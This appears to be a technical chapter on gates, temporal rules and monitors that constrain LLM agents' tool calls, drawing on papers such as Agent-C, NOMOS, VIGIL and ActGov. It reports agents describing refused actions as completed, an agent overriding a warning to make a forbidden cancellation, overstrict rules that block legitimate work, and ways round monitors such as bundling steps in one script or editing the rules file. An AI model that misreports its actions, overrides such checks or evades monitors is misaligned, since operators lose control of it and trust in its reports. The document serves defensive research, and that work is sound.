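Under the benchmark's retail policy, a refund "must either go to the original payment method, or an existing gift card". Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, translate this into the rule language of their system, Agent-C:

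`state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")`

The `state` part looks up the order in the database, using a read-only function that the shop's developers supply. The symbol `||` means "or", and `contains` searches the text of the payment ID. The tool that processes returns may run only if the whole condition is true.

Suppose the customer paid for the kettle with credit_card_1111 and also has gift_card_2222 in their account. The agent could propose four different destinations for the refund:

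| Proposed destination | Original method? | ID contains "gift_card"? | Formula | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| credit_card_1111 | Yes | No | Allows | Allows |
| gift_card_2222 | No | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| paypal_3333 | No | No | Refuses | Refuses |
| gift_card_9999, not in the account | No | Yes | Allows | Refuses |

The formula handles the first three correctly. In a test by Kamath and colleagues, a simulated customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal, and Agent-C refused.

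The last row shows a mistake in the formula. It checks that the ID contains the text "gift_card" but not that the card exists in the customer's account, so an invented card number or another customer's card would pass. Kamath and colleagues describe the formula as a faithful translation, but it leaves out the word "existing". Both of their hostile tests of refund destinations used PayPal accounts, so neither could reveal the mistake. The return tool may still block these refunds if it makes its own check.

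The fix is short. Agent-C's retail setup already has a function, `payment_method_works`, that looks up whether the customer has a payment method and can use it. With $o$ for the order and $m$ for the proposed method, the corrected rule is

$$\text{same}(o, m) \;\lor\; \big(\text{contains}(m, \text{"gift\_card"}) \land \text{works}(o, m)\big).$$

The setup's instructions reserve this function for exchanges and item changes. Also, "can use it" may include having enough balance, which doesn't matter for a refund. A new function that only checks whether the card is in the account would be cleaner.

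The word "original" in the policy is also ambiguous, because customers may change their payment method before the shop ships. The lookup compares the proposed method with the *last* one on the order. Using the last one is probably right, because the shop refunds the first method when the customer switches.

### Identifying the customer first

"Identify the user before opening an order" can't be a condition on the database, because looking someone up doesn't change anything there. It has to be a condition on the *trace*, Agent-C's list of every call so far with its inputs and outputs. The language has a `Before` rule for this purpose. In ordinary logic, the rule for opening an order $o$ is roughly

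$$\forall t:\ \text{open}_t(o) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ \text{lookup}_{t'} = u \,\land\, u \neq \text{error} \,\land\, \text{owner}(o) = u.$$

Before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up a customer by email, and the order must belong to that customer. The second condition matters because in one test a customer gave her real name and email, then asked to return a laptop from somebody else's order. An agent under a different rule system identified her correctly and then tried to open that order.

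The printed rule accepts only an email lookup, although the policy also allows a lookup by name and postcode. A complete version needs a second `Before` rule, joined to the first by "or".

Agent-C also has an `After` rule, which can require, for instance, that an agent close a file after opening it. A program can enforce a `Before` rule by refusing any action that breaks it, but an `After` rule is broken when a required action never happens, which leaves no action to refuse. Agent-C therefore accepts the actions so far as long as some continuation could still satisfy every rule, and checks again when the agent tries to finish.

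Agent-C relies on the agent to record a customer's confirmation in the trace by calling a tool named `action_confirmed`. The rule checks that this call came before the change, so an agent that mistakes "maybe" for "yes" would pass. The approval also doesn't expire. In the printed rule for cancellations, the approval includes only the action and the order. If a shop wrote its rule for address changes the same way, a customer could approve one address and the agent could save another.

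### State machines and temporal rules

A *finite state machine* is a transition system with a finite number of states, so its rules fit in a table. The table below covers orders under the retail policy. Each cell gives the new status, and a dash means the gate refuses the action.

| Current status | Cancel | Change address | Change items | Return | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Cancelled | Pending | Pending (items modified) | – | – |
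| Delivered | – | – | – | Return requested | Exchange requested |
| Any other status | – | – | – | – | – |

The table shows that a customer who wants a new address and different items must change the address first. Drawing up the table also reveals that the policy's opening list of four statuses omits three that appear later.

A state machine is a poor fit for the identification rule because it would need separate states for every combination of customer and order. *Temporal logic* suits the rule better. It extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", which describe sequences of events. The basic version, linear temporal logic, uses a fixed set of yes-or-no facts. A first-order version adds variables, so one rule can cover every customer and every order. Agent-C's language is close to the first-order version but has no way to express "next", so it can't require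 one action to come immediately after another.

A complete precondition for a return is that the order's status is "delivered", the refund will go to a permitted destination, the agent has already identified the owner, and the customer has approved this particular return.

### Turning a policy into rules automatically

Writing these rules by hand takes time, and someone has to revise them whenever the policy changes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that produces rules from the policy document and uses a language model for only one step.

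A person first prepares a list of conditions that a program can check, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The list for three τ²-bench domains has 34 conditions. Two tables record which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. The system then works as follows:

1. A program splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model reads each clause and completes the phrase "block when" with a condition from the list, along with the tools it applies to. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
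3. A program checks each proposed rule for defects, and repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. Rules that appear in a majority of the five attempts survive, and the program saves each with the sentence it came from.

When the model wrote rules freely, they sometimes blocked the case the policy permits. The fixed phrase in step 2 solved this problem. A program also decides whether a rule is a prohibition or a precondition. The choice matters because, when a fact is missing, a prohibition allows the action and a precondition refuses it.

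The checks in step 3 are *static*, which means that they examine the rules without running the agent. They found the following defects among 79 proposed rules for the airline and 53 for the shop:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
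| No available tool can ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the program can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

The first defect is the most damaging. The model turned the instruction "authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. No conversation could have got past identification. The repair exempts those two tools and leaves the rest of the rule in place.

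Another check looks for contradictory rules, such as one that requires an order to be pending and another that requires it to be delivered before the same tool may run. When NOMOS loads a file with such a conflict, it detaches both rules from the tool. The tool is then usable again, but neither rule restricts it, so a person should review every conflict.

Voting and merging duplicates left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. To see what the static checks contributed, Yu and colleagues turned them off for a separate set of proposals. Of the resulting rules, 8 of the 14 for airlines and 3 of the 5 for retail couldn't work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules required authentication, but the airline domain has no tool for that, so the rule would have blocked every call.

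The static checks test for deadlocks one rule at a time, so two rules can pass even though each blocks the tool that the other needs.

### Replaying past runs

A rule can have none of these defects and still block the right action. For example, one phone company's instruction was to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model turned this into a rule against sending a request while a bill is overdue, the only time the company should send one.

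NOMOS looks for such rules by replaying recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate completed its task. For each pair of a rule and a tool, a program counts how many of the agent's calls the rule would have refused. The payment rule would have refused 47 of 49 calls (95.9%), above the 90% level at which NOMOS flags a pair. The same condition guarded the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to keep the condition on this tool and detach it from the other.

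The replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail rules. The highest refusal rate was 5 in 6 booking calls, mostly because NOMOS requires a new confirmation for every change and the recorded agent often made several changes after one "yes". A successful conversation can contain an improper call, so refusing a call from one isn't always a mistake. The replay also can't detect rules that are too weak, since those refuse nothing.

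Yu and colleagues then ran agents with the finished rules and measured violations against a separate, hand-written set of rules. The share of state-changing calls that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retail agent. The airline agent made fewer changes, 116 instead of 353, but completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, though that difference could be chance. Its improvement in completing the same task on two, three or four repeated attempts was statistically significant. The retail agent's success rate didn't change significantly. The code is proprietary, but the paper prints every rule, so a reader can compare each one with the policy.

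### Errors that survive the checks

The model omitted the refund rule discussed above from NOMOS's retail rules, and static checks can't detect a missing rule. The hand-written set also missed improper refund destinations until an audit using another language model found a case. When Yu and colleagues added the refund rule and one against exchanging an item for itself, the measured violation rate with NOMOS in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9% because the measurement covered more of the policy. The agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

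Kang and colleagues found fewer omissions when they compared a model-written checklist with the airline policy by hand. The checklist covered 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly. It missed one, the ban on changing cabin after the customer has flown any part of the trip. It also listed three free bags instead of four for one group of passengers.

Ambiguous wording can change the results even more. The airline policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before the agent changes the database, but it is unclear whether one "yes" can cover several changes the agent has just listed. Of the changes made without a gate, 66.3% were violations if every change needs its own "yes", and 36.8% were if one can cover the whole list. The strict reading can also block a change the customer has approved. In one conversation, a customer approved a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting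 error, and NOMOS refused the second attempt because the first had used up the approval. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a person.

A rule that blocks a whole tool can also block changes the policy permits. Basic-economy passengers can't change their flights, but they may change their cabin, and the airline has a single tool for both. NOMOS's rule blocks that tool for every basic-economy reservation. In a sample the team audited, all 15 refusals under this rule were of attempts to change only the cabin. At least four refusals were clearly wrong, and some of the other attempts may have broken different rules. The hand-written set contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it. A better rule would compare the flights in the call with those in the reservation and refuse only if they differ.

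Some policy terms, such as "a reasonable goodwill payment", have no matching field in any database for a program to look up. The shop can replace the phrase with a number, such as £10, or send these cases to a person. It can also let a language model decide, but then the rule is no longer a fixed condition. Even plain requirements can be hard for a program to check. The hand-written set doesn't test whether the agent listed the details before asking for a "yes", because Yu and colleagues considered that impossible for a program to check. NOMOS decides whether a user has asked for a change by searching the user's messages for verbs such as "update" or "pay". It refused one legitimate request to "add" a calendar event because "add" wasn't among the verbs.

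A rule can also match the policy and still block ordinary work. For an agent in a workplace chat program, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy against malicious instructions hidden in messages. The resulting rules let the agent use only channels, people and links that the user had named. They stopped every attack in the main test, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.5%, because much of the work involves following up on things it finds in messages. Translating the policy into rules more accurately wouldn't help, because the policy itself is too strict.

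The hardest errors to notice are in rules that run but don't mean what was intended. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy. The model's rule for opening a customer's profile, as printed in the paper, requires the agent to have looked up someone by email, but doesn't require that person to be the customer whose profile it opens. The hand-written version also requires that.

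The model also added six conditions, for example that the agent must open the profile before cancelling an order, and joined them with "or". Each condition is true whenever the agent doesn't use the tool it covers. The combined rule could therefore fail only if the agent used all six tools in one conversation and broke the condition for each, so it adds almost no protection.

Kamath and colleagues consider both versions correct. The two sets of rules scored the same on the benchmark's ordinary tasks because honest customers rarely ask to see someone else's profile. A single test in which the agent identifies one customer and then opens another's profile would have shown the difference.

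## Blocking forbidden changes before they run

A written rule takes effect only when a program applies it. This program, called a gate, sits between the model and the tools and allows or blocks each proposed change before it runs.

### One cancellation, from request to refusal

In one airline conversation from τ²-bench, which Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) describe in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a simulated customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation. The airline allows this only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has suitable insurance. None of these is true, but the customer confirms the request when asked, and the agent goes along with it. The gate then handles the cancellation in four steps:

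1. The model writes a call to `cancel_reservation`. The runtime passes the call to the gate instead of running the tool.
2. The gate reads the reservation from the database, including the booking time, the cabin, the insurance and the status of each flight.
3. It evaluates the rule with those values and finds that all four conditions are false.
4. It returns a refusal that gives the rule and the reason. The agent receives this where the tool's receipt would have been, and the tool never runs.

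The agent then explained the four conditions to the customer and left the reservation alone, which was the correct outcome. If any condition had been true, the gate would have let the call through unchanged.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define this kind of gate as a function that only reads the database:

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{refuse}\}$$

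The gate doesn't take the conversation as input, so a customer's claims can't change its decision. In one test task, a customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, and agents without it in at most 1 of 16.

A gate can also hold an action until a person approves or rejects it. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The user has a son called Bob, but might also have a new colleague with the same name. The paper's rule pauses any transfer to someone who isn't a verified family member and asks the user to confirm it.

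The designer also has to choose what happens when the gate fails. Reddy and colleagues let the call through if their gate crashes. This keeps a programming error from blocking legitimate work, but the same error removes the protection without anyone noticing. Agent-C, the rule system from the previous section, discards any call that its checking program doesn't positively approve, which is safer for payments.

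### What the guarantee depends on

A gate is guaranteed to block forbidden changes only if every change passes through it, the agent cannot alter it, and the facts it checked are still true when the change takes effect. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) states the first two conditions as assumptions.

An agent that has the database password can break the first condition by skipping the tools and editing the refund table directly. Scripts cause a less obvious problem. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that requires an integrity check after an agent writes an archive and before it deletes the original file. The agent wrote the archive and deleted the file in one script, so the paper's monitor detected only a single script call and missed the violation.

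*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that handles scripts by running each command in a disposable copy of the file system. The program records what the command does there and keeps the changes only if the rules permit all of them.

The second condition depends mostly on where the gate runs. If the agent can edit the file containing the rules, it might change them to get past an error message.

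### Two agents and one balance

The third condition can fail even when the gate works perfectly. Suppose a customer has £100 on a gift card and is talking to two of the shop's agents in separate windows.

| Moment | Agent A, selling a £70 kettle | Agent B, selling a £60 toaster | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads £100 and allows the sale | | £100 |
| 2 | | Gate reads £100 and allows the sale | £100 |
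| 3 | Tool subtracts £70 | | £30 |
| 4 | | Tool subtracts £60 | −£30 |

Both gates applied the right rule to the right balance, but the balance changed between agent B's check and agent B's sale. Programmers call this a check-then-act error. If each tool stores a new balance calculated from its earlier reading, agent B's tool overwrites £30 with £40. The balance then looks normal, although the shop has sold goods worth £130 and deducted only £60 from the card.

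A faster gate makes the error rarer but doesn't prevent it. The shop has to combine the check and the change into one step, which an ordinary database can do:

`UPDATE gift_cards SET balance = balance - 60 WHERE id = 2222 AND balance >= 60`

If two such commands arrive together, the database applies them one at a time. After the first, the balance is £30, so the second command's condition fails and nothing changes. The tool then has to report that the sale failed. A gate that only reads the database can't provide this protection, so the final check belongs in the tool or the database.

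Actions held for approval have the same weakness over a longer period. If a manager approves a refund an hour after the agent proposed it, another agent may already have paid it, so the gate should check again after approval. Kamath and colleagues state that Agent-C's guarantee assumes no other process changes the data. The airline tests below can't reveal this failure, because only one agent works on each copy of the database.

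### What stopping an action can't achieve

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. According to the summary in Basin et al. (2012), such a mechanism can enforce only policies that a *safety property* can describe.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, for example that the shop never refunds a kettle before the customer returns it. Once a run has broken such a rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. If $P$ is the set of acceptable runs, then

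$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some finite beginning of } \sigma \text{ has no continuation in } P.$$

A monitor can therefore wait until the next action would complete such a beginning, and refuse that action.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines a *liveness property* as a requirement that some good thing eventually happens, such as "The shop refunds every returned kettle." However long the customer has waited, the refund could still come, so the rule is never definitely broken and, as with Agent-C's `After` rules, a monitor has no action to refuse. If the rule adds "within 14 days", it is definitely broken on day 15 without a refund, but a gate can't prevent this because the rule is broken by the passing of time rather than by an action the gate could refuse.

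The shop has other ways to get the refund paid. A gate can stop the agent from closing a case until the refund exists, although the agent might then leave the case open. A monitor can report the missing refund when the run ends, which is how Li and colleagues handle duties that depend on a later step. The most reliable solution is an ordinary program that pays all outstanding refunds every night.

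Zhang and colleagues measured how much this limit matters. In their own test, an agent works through a purchasing project while a simulated user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and mentions finished ones again. An attempt succeeds only if the agent carries out each required step exactly once and does nothing else. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of attempts with only the conversation. When the software also showed it an accurate checklist, it succeeded in 55%, often repeating steps that the checklist marked as done. With a gate and an instruction each turn about whether the requested step was allowed, it succeeded in 98%.

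That last figure is a poor measure of the model, because a trivial program that tries to carry out every request scores 100% behind the same gate if the gate's record of the project is correct. Most of the errors that remained with the gate were omissions, of which there were 68 across ten versions of the test. In 35 of them, the gate's record wrongly marked the step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined a step after getting the software's go-ahead, and in the other 16 it gave a wrong code or order number.

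The gate also depends heavily on the accuracy of its record. When Zhang and colleagues added an average of 0.8 errors per project to the record, success fell from 98% to 72%. With 6.5 errors per project, it fell to 6%.

### Gates that only read the database

Reddy and colleagues tested four small gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. They chose these tasks because the airline's tools carry out many changes that the policy forbids. Without gates, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool returning an error.

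In a test with five attempts at each task, the gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts in the original test from 8% to 26%. Gates can raise success because a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong final state, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to finish correctly.

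The replication shows that the gain wasn't luck, but it used the same 50 tasks, which Reddy and colleagues had access to when they wrote the gates. They also didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. For the newer GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test had no replication, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 21 percentage points.

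They also compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution to check whether the refusal was right. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that wasn't in the main test.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this reservation eligible for cancellation? | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record it wants to change? | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 2 | 40 |
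| Do the basic-economy rules permit this? | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was nearly always wrong. It gave the same verdict every time it saw the same facts, which made its mistakes repeatable.

Gates added nothing where the tools already checked the rules. In retail, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a faulty gate that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

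Zhang and colleagues ran a similar airline test with two attempts per task. They compared a gate with two weaker ways of using the same rules. In the first, the software showed the agent the relevant facts from the database and the rules those facts triggered. In the second, it stopped a forbidden call with a warning but ran the call if the agent repeated it. A *wrongful write* here is any change that isn't in the reference solution.

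| Setup for Qwen3-235B | Successful attempts (of 100) | Attempts with a wrongful write (of 100) | Rule-breaking changes that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39 | 54 | 26 |
| Facts and triggered rules shown | 52 | 38 | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49 | 44 | 8 |
| Gate | 54 | 35 | 0 |

The gate refused 33 calls and raised success by 15 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 26. The three setups that used the rules had similar success rates, so the gate's clear advantage is that it let no rule-breaking change run. The agent repeated 9 of the 30 calls that triggered a warning, and 8 of the repeated calls still broke a rule. In one case, it went ahead with a cancellation "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said a colleague had promised it.

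Even with the gate, 35 attempts still included wrongful writes, because a change can follow every rule and still be wrong. For example, the agent might book the wrong flight for a passenger who is entitled to book one.

The gate made no clear difference for another model, Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Its actions would have broken a rule in only 3.5% of attempts, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. The rate was 3% for an even smaller model, so size doesn't predict how much an agent needs a gate. An operator can find out how much an agent needs one beforehand by running the rules over past conversations and counting the violations.

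Qwen3-235B wrote the gate's 16 rules from the policy document. The finished set would have blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions, but Zhang and colleagues had already used reference solutions to correct two kinds of rule. When they had a model translate the policy again without those corrections, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49 changes, mostly because its version of the basic-economy rules was stricter.

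### Checking the call while the model writes it

Agent-C acts earlier. After the model writes a tool's name and arguments, Agent-C tests whether the run could still satisfy every rule with this call added. It does this with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. If the run couldn't satisfy the rules, Agent-C deletes the call from the model's output and has the model write another, which can steer it toward a permitted action.

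Deleting and rewriting requires access to the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, which the companies behind Claude and GPT-5 don't provide. For those models, Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if the call isn't allowed. Kamath and colleagues could compare the two methods on Qwen3-8B, which completed 42.1% of retail tasks with deleting and rewriting and 36.5% with prompting again.

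Agent-C raised the share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and the share for GPT-5 from 83.7% to 100%. These figures are averages over ordinary tasks and hostile ones, in which a simulated customer tries to get something the rules forbid.

| Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 without Agent-C | GPT-5 without Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail (115) | 93.0% | 91.9% |
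| Ordinary airline (50) | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Hostile retail (17) | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| Hostile airline (17) | 47.1% | 78.4% |

Sonnet followed the rules in most ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 hostile ones. A shop whose customers are mostly honest would therefore benefit less than the averages suggest. Both models are more than a year old, and a current model may break fewer rules on its own.

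Kamath and colleagues report that overall task success rose by 3.4 points for Sonnet and 4.5 for GPT-5. Gains on ordinary retail and airline tasks, reported separately, range from 1.5 to 4.8 points. They count a task as successful only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule, so some of the gain may come from tasks that the unguarded agent finished by breaking one.

The 100% follows from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the run so far, $\tau$, complies with the rules $\Psi$, and Agent-C releases a call $c$, then the longer run also complies:

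$$\tau \vdash \Psi \;\Rightarrow\; (\tau \text{ followed by } c) \vdash \Psi$$

An empty run normally breaks no rule that forbids something, so by repeating this step the agent can never reach a forbidden call. But this guarantee covers only the rules as written in $\Psi$. The printed refund rule allows a refund to an invented gift card. Sonnet's weaker rules for the same shop also scored 100% with ordinary customers, as would an empty set of rules.

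Agent-C also takes time. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 480 seconds, compared with 333 without it.

### Monitoring a whole run

Some violations are visible only across several steps. Li and colleagues describe an agent that processes video from a moving car. One program estimates how the camera moved, and another uses this estimate to pick out pedestrians and other vehicles. The instructions require a check of the estimate before anything uses it. Each call looked correct by itself, but the agent checked only the final output.

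Their monitor, VIGIL, works on the agent's history up to the proposed call:

1. A program converts each earlier call into a standard record of the action, its named values, whether it succeeded and part of its output.
2. A language model translates the written instructions into rules, using only actions and values that appear in those records.
3. A solver tests whether the records are consistent with each rule.
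4. If they aren't, VIGIL identifies the call at fault, and the runtime blocks it.

In the video example, the rule is

$$\forall e:\ \text{uses}(e, M) \Rightarrow \exists e' < e:\ \text{checks}(e', M).$$

The records contain a proposed use of $M$ and no earlier check, so VIGIL blocks the use.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs. It caught 69 of the 72 runs with violations and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 80. An LLM judge that read each whole run caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec, which checks one pending action at a time, caught 34 and wrongly flagged 12.

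Nearly half of these runs contained violations. If violations were as rare as the unsupported claims in the earlier example of 1,000 claims, only about a third of VIGIL's alarms would be right. The test also used recordings, so it doesn't show whether agents would recover after a block.

VIGIL took an average of 4.38 seconds per run. The solver took 0.27 seconds of that, and nearly all the rest went to the language model's translation, which an operator could store and reuse. The translation also causes some false alarms. One set of instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the model dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged the agent for moving a single meeting.

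Tether does more of the proof before the agent runs. Sistla and colleagues wrote its rules in Lean, the proof language that EG-VAR uses for answers from tables, and proved that no sequence of permitted actions can break certain requirements, such as keeping secret files off the network. They report that Tether stopped every harmful run within its scope and wrongly blocked 4.7% of ordinary ones. Its scope excludes harm that breaks no rule about files or networks, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. Watching every operation also slowed their tests, though they didn't measure by how much.

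### What refusals cost

Suppose that a gate makes $T$ correct refusals and $F$ wrong ones. If a forbidden change would cost $L$ and a wrong refusal costs $c$, the gate is worth having when

$$T L > F c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{L}{c} > \frac{F}{T}.$$

For the gate that requires the agent to read a record first, $F/T$ is 20/70, or about 0.3, so it pays even if a wrong refusal does three times as much harm as a forbidden change. For the baggage gate it is 40/2, so a wrong baggage change would have to cost 20 times as much as a wrong refusal. (This treats each refusal as a separate case, although an agent may try the same forbidden change several times.)

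ActGov is meant to stop attacks in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A solver searches the rules for gaps before anyone uses them, and a simple fixed program checks each call during a run. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on the AgentDyn benchmark, ActGov cut successful attacks from 8.6% to 0.7% of attacked runs, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 76.7% to 60.0%.

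If 100 of 10,000 runs were under attack, ActGov would prevent about 8 successful attacks, and the agent would fail nearly 1,700 more tasks, or about 200 for each attack prevented. A bank might accept this for large transfers, but a shop probably wouldn't for address changes. The number of extra failures also varies by model, and with Qwen3.6-flash there was no loss on ordinary tasks in the same benchmark.

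The rules also have to fit the agent's tasks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested DeepSeek's agent with rules developed for a different benchmark. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of ordinary tasks.

Gates do worst when they depend on a judgement that can't be checked against a database. In the PM-Bench benchmark, an agent has to notice in short stories when it is time to do something it planned earlier. Zhang and colleagues had a gate enforce a language model's judgement of what was due. This lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 0.63 to 0.55. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due.

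A refusal can also lead to a false report. In the purchasing test, the gate at first notified the agent of a refusal only on the next turn. By then, with Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's messages to the user had already described 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. When the software added a notice in the same turn, none of the 89 refused actions were described that way, and the success rate stayed the same.

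An agent may not find another way to do a task even after a clear refusal. In one airline task, Reddy and colleagues saw an agent repeatedly propose forbidden changes and fail all five attempts. Transferring the task to a person after a set number of refusals would at least stop the loop.

Holding an action for a person to review often does less harm than refusing it, since the customer only has to wait. But 40 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were wrong, so a reviewer would have had to overrule those, and might well have allowed the other two actions by mistake.

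## Confirming effects and keeping the history accurate

Neither a gate's permission nor a success receipt shows that the intended change is now in the recorded state. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* using the example of an agent that redesigns a battery cooling plate, which has channels that carry coolant.

The current plate has eight channels, each 1.5 mm wide. A simplified calculation puts its hottest point at 43.2 °C, above the limit of 40 °C. The agent proposes twelve channels, each 1.6 mm wide, which would lower the hottest point to 39.4 °C by the same calculation. (These numbers are illustrative.) The agent edits the shape in a CAD program, divides it into a mesh of small cells, and simulates the flow through the mesh. It then asks for the new design to replace the official version, or *baseline*.

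The CAD program may save the file and return "success" while the channels stay 1.5 mm wide. The gate was right to allow the edit, and the receipt correctly records the save, but the design hasn't changed. Or the width may change while the simulation still uses the mesh of the old plate. The simulation then runs normally and produces a valid report about the wrong geometry. With these numbers, the mix-up would make a good design look too hot, but with other numbers it could make a bad design look safe.

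### From permission to commit

Wang and colleagues' state machine doesn't let the receipt settle the matter. Slightly simplified, a change goes through six steps:

1. **Fix the context.** The system records which versions of the design, requirements and rules it will use.
2. **Admit the action.** The plan must cover every requirement, and the agent must have permission for this action.
3. **Run the tool.**
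4. **Observe the effect.** A program reads the saved design and compares it with the old one. The channels must now be 1.6 mm wide, and the mounting points must not have moved.
5. **Judge the evidence.** The system checks that the simulations belong to this geometry and cover both required flow rates. It then checks the temperature and pressure against the limits.
6. **Commit.** Just before replacing the baseline, the system confirms that the baseline, the new design and the rules are still the versions it judged. If any of them has changed, it must assess the design again.

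Step 6 prevents the error in the gift-card example, where the balance changed between the check and the sale. The prototype stopped the commit in all 200 test runs in which the baseline changed just before the commit.

Step 5 answers two questions that a single "verification complete" message would merge: whether there is enough evidence, and whether the design passes. In one simulation, the pump delivered only 1 litre per minute and the plate reached 74.85 °C. The evidence was complete, and the design failed. (The simulation used a turbulence model for a flow too slow to be turbulent, so the temperature itself isn't reliable.)

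A result can also arrive after the agent's permission has run out. In another test, a simulation took about 91 seconds and the permission lasted 60. The system let the job finish, held the result separately, and compared the current versions with the ones the job had used. It accepted the result only if they matched.

The program that observes the effect can be wrong. Wang and colleagues also had agents design metal brackets with real CAD tools. For 18 brackets that the agents committed, the CAD tool recorded that the design had not preserved the mounting interface. But the program that passed this record to the rules always reported a match, so the failures never reached the rules. A later audit script passed 17 of the 18.

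In one of these brackets, the agent had moved a mounting hole by 15.5 mm, which put its centre at 120.5 mm on a plate about 120 mm long. With a hole radius of 3.2 mm, the distance from the hole to the edge was

$$120 - 120.5 - 3.2 = -3.7 \text{ mm},$$

where the minimum was 4 mm. After the team corrected the program, a replay of the same records rejected all 18 brackets and accepted a normal one. The replay used the CAD tool's records and didn't measure the finished shapes, so it shows only that the negative facts now reach the rules.

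A check can also be missing. If the requirements mention hole diameter and nobody has written a program to measure it, a system that looks only at check results will find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues' design therefore lists every requirement in advance, along with its check and the facts that check needs, and counts a requirement without a working check as unknown. The prototype doesn't yet do this in general.

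### Why "hold" is different from "reject"

A system that can't read the channel width knows less than one that has read it and found 1.5 mm. Let $V$ be the set of confirmed violations and $U$ the set of required facts that are still unknown. The decision is

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } V \text{ is not empty} \\ \text{hold} & \text{if } V \text{ is empty and } U \text{ is not} \\ \text{accept} & \text{if both are empty and every required check has run} \end{cases}$$

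A confirmed violation leads to rejection even if other facts are missing. The system still records which facts are missing, because somebody may need them to repair the design.

The system can recheck a held design unchanged once the missing fact is available, but a rejected design has to change. If the software records both outcomes as "failed", the agent may redesign a sound plate because a database was offline. It may also keep collecting reports about a plate that is known to be faulty, to try to get it approved.

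In one test, the software held the agent's first attempt in eight kinds of case. In seven of them, the agent supplied the missing evidence and finished within two turns in all 14 runs. The eighth involved an upgrade that the agent couldn't approve by itself, and both runs went to a person.

Holding has a cost, which Wang and colleagues measured by randomly hiding four required facts, with 200 runs at each level.

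| Chance that each fact is missing | Sound changes put on hold | Hazardous changes allowed if "unknown" counts as "pass" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 2 of 200 |
| 5% | 22.5% | 13 of 200 |
| 10% | 35.0% | 23 of 200 |
| 20% | 55.5% | 48 of 200 |

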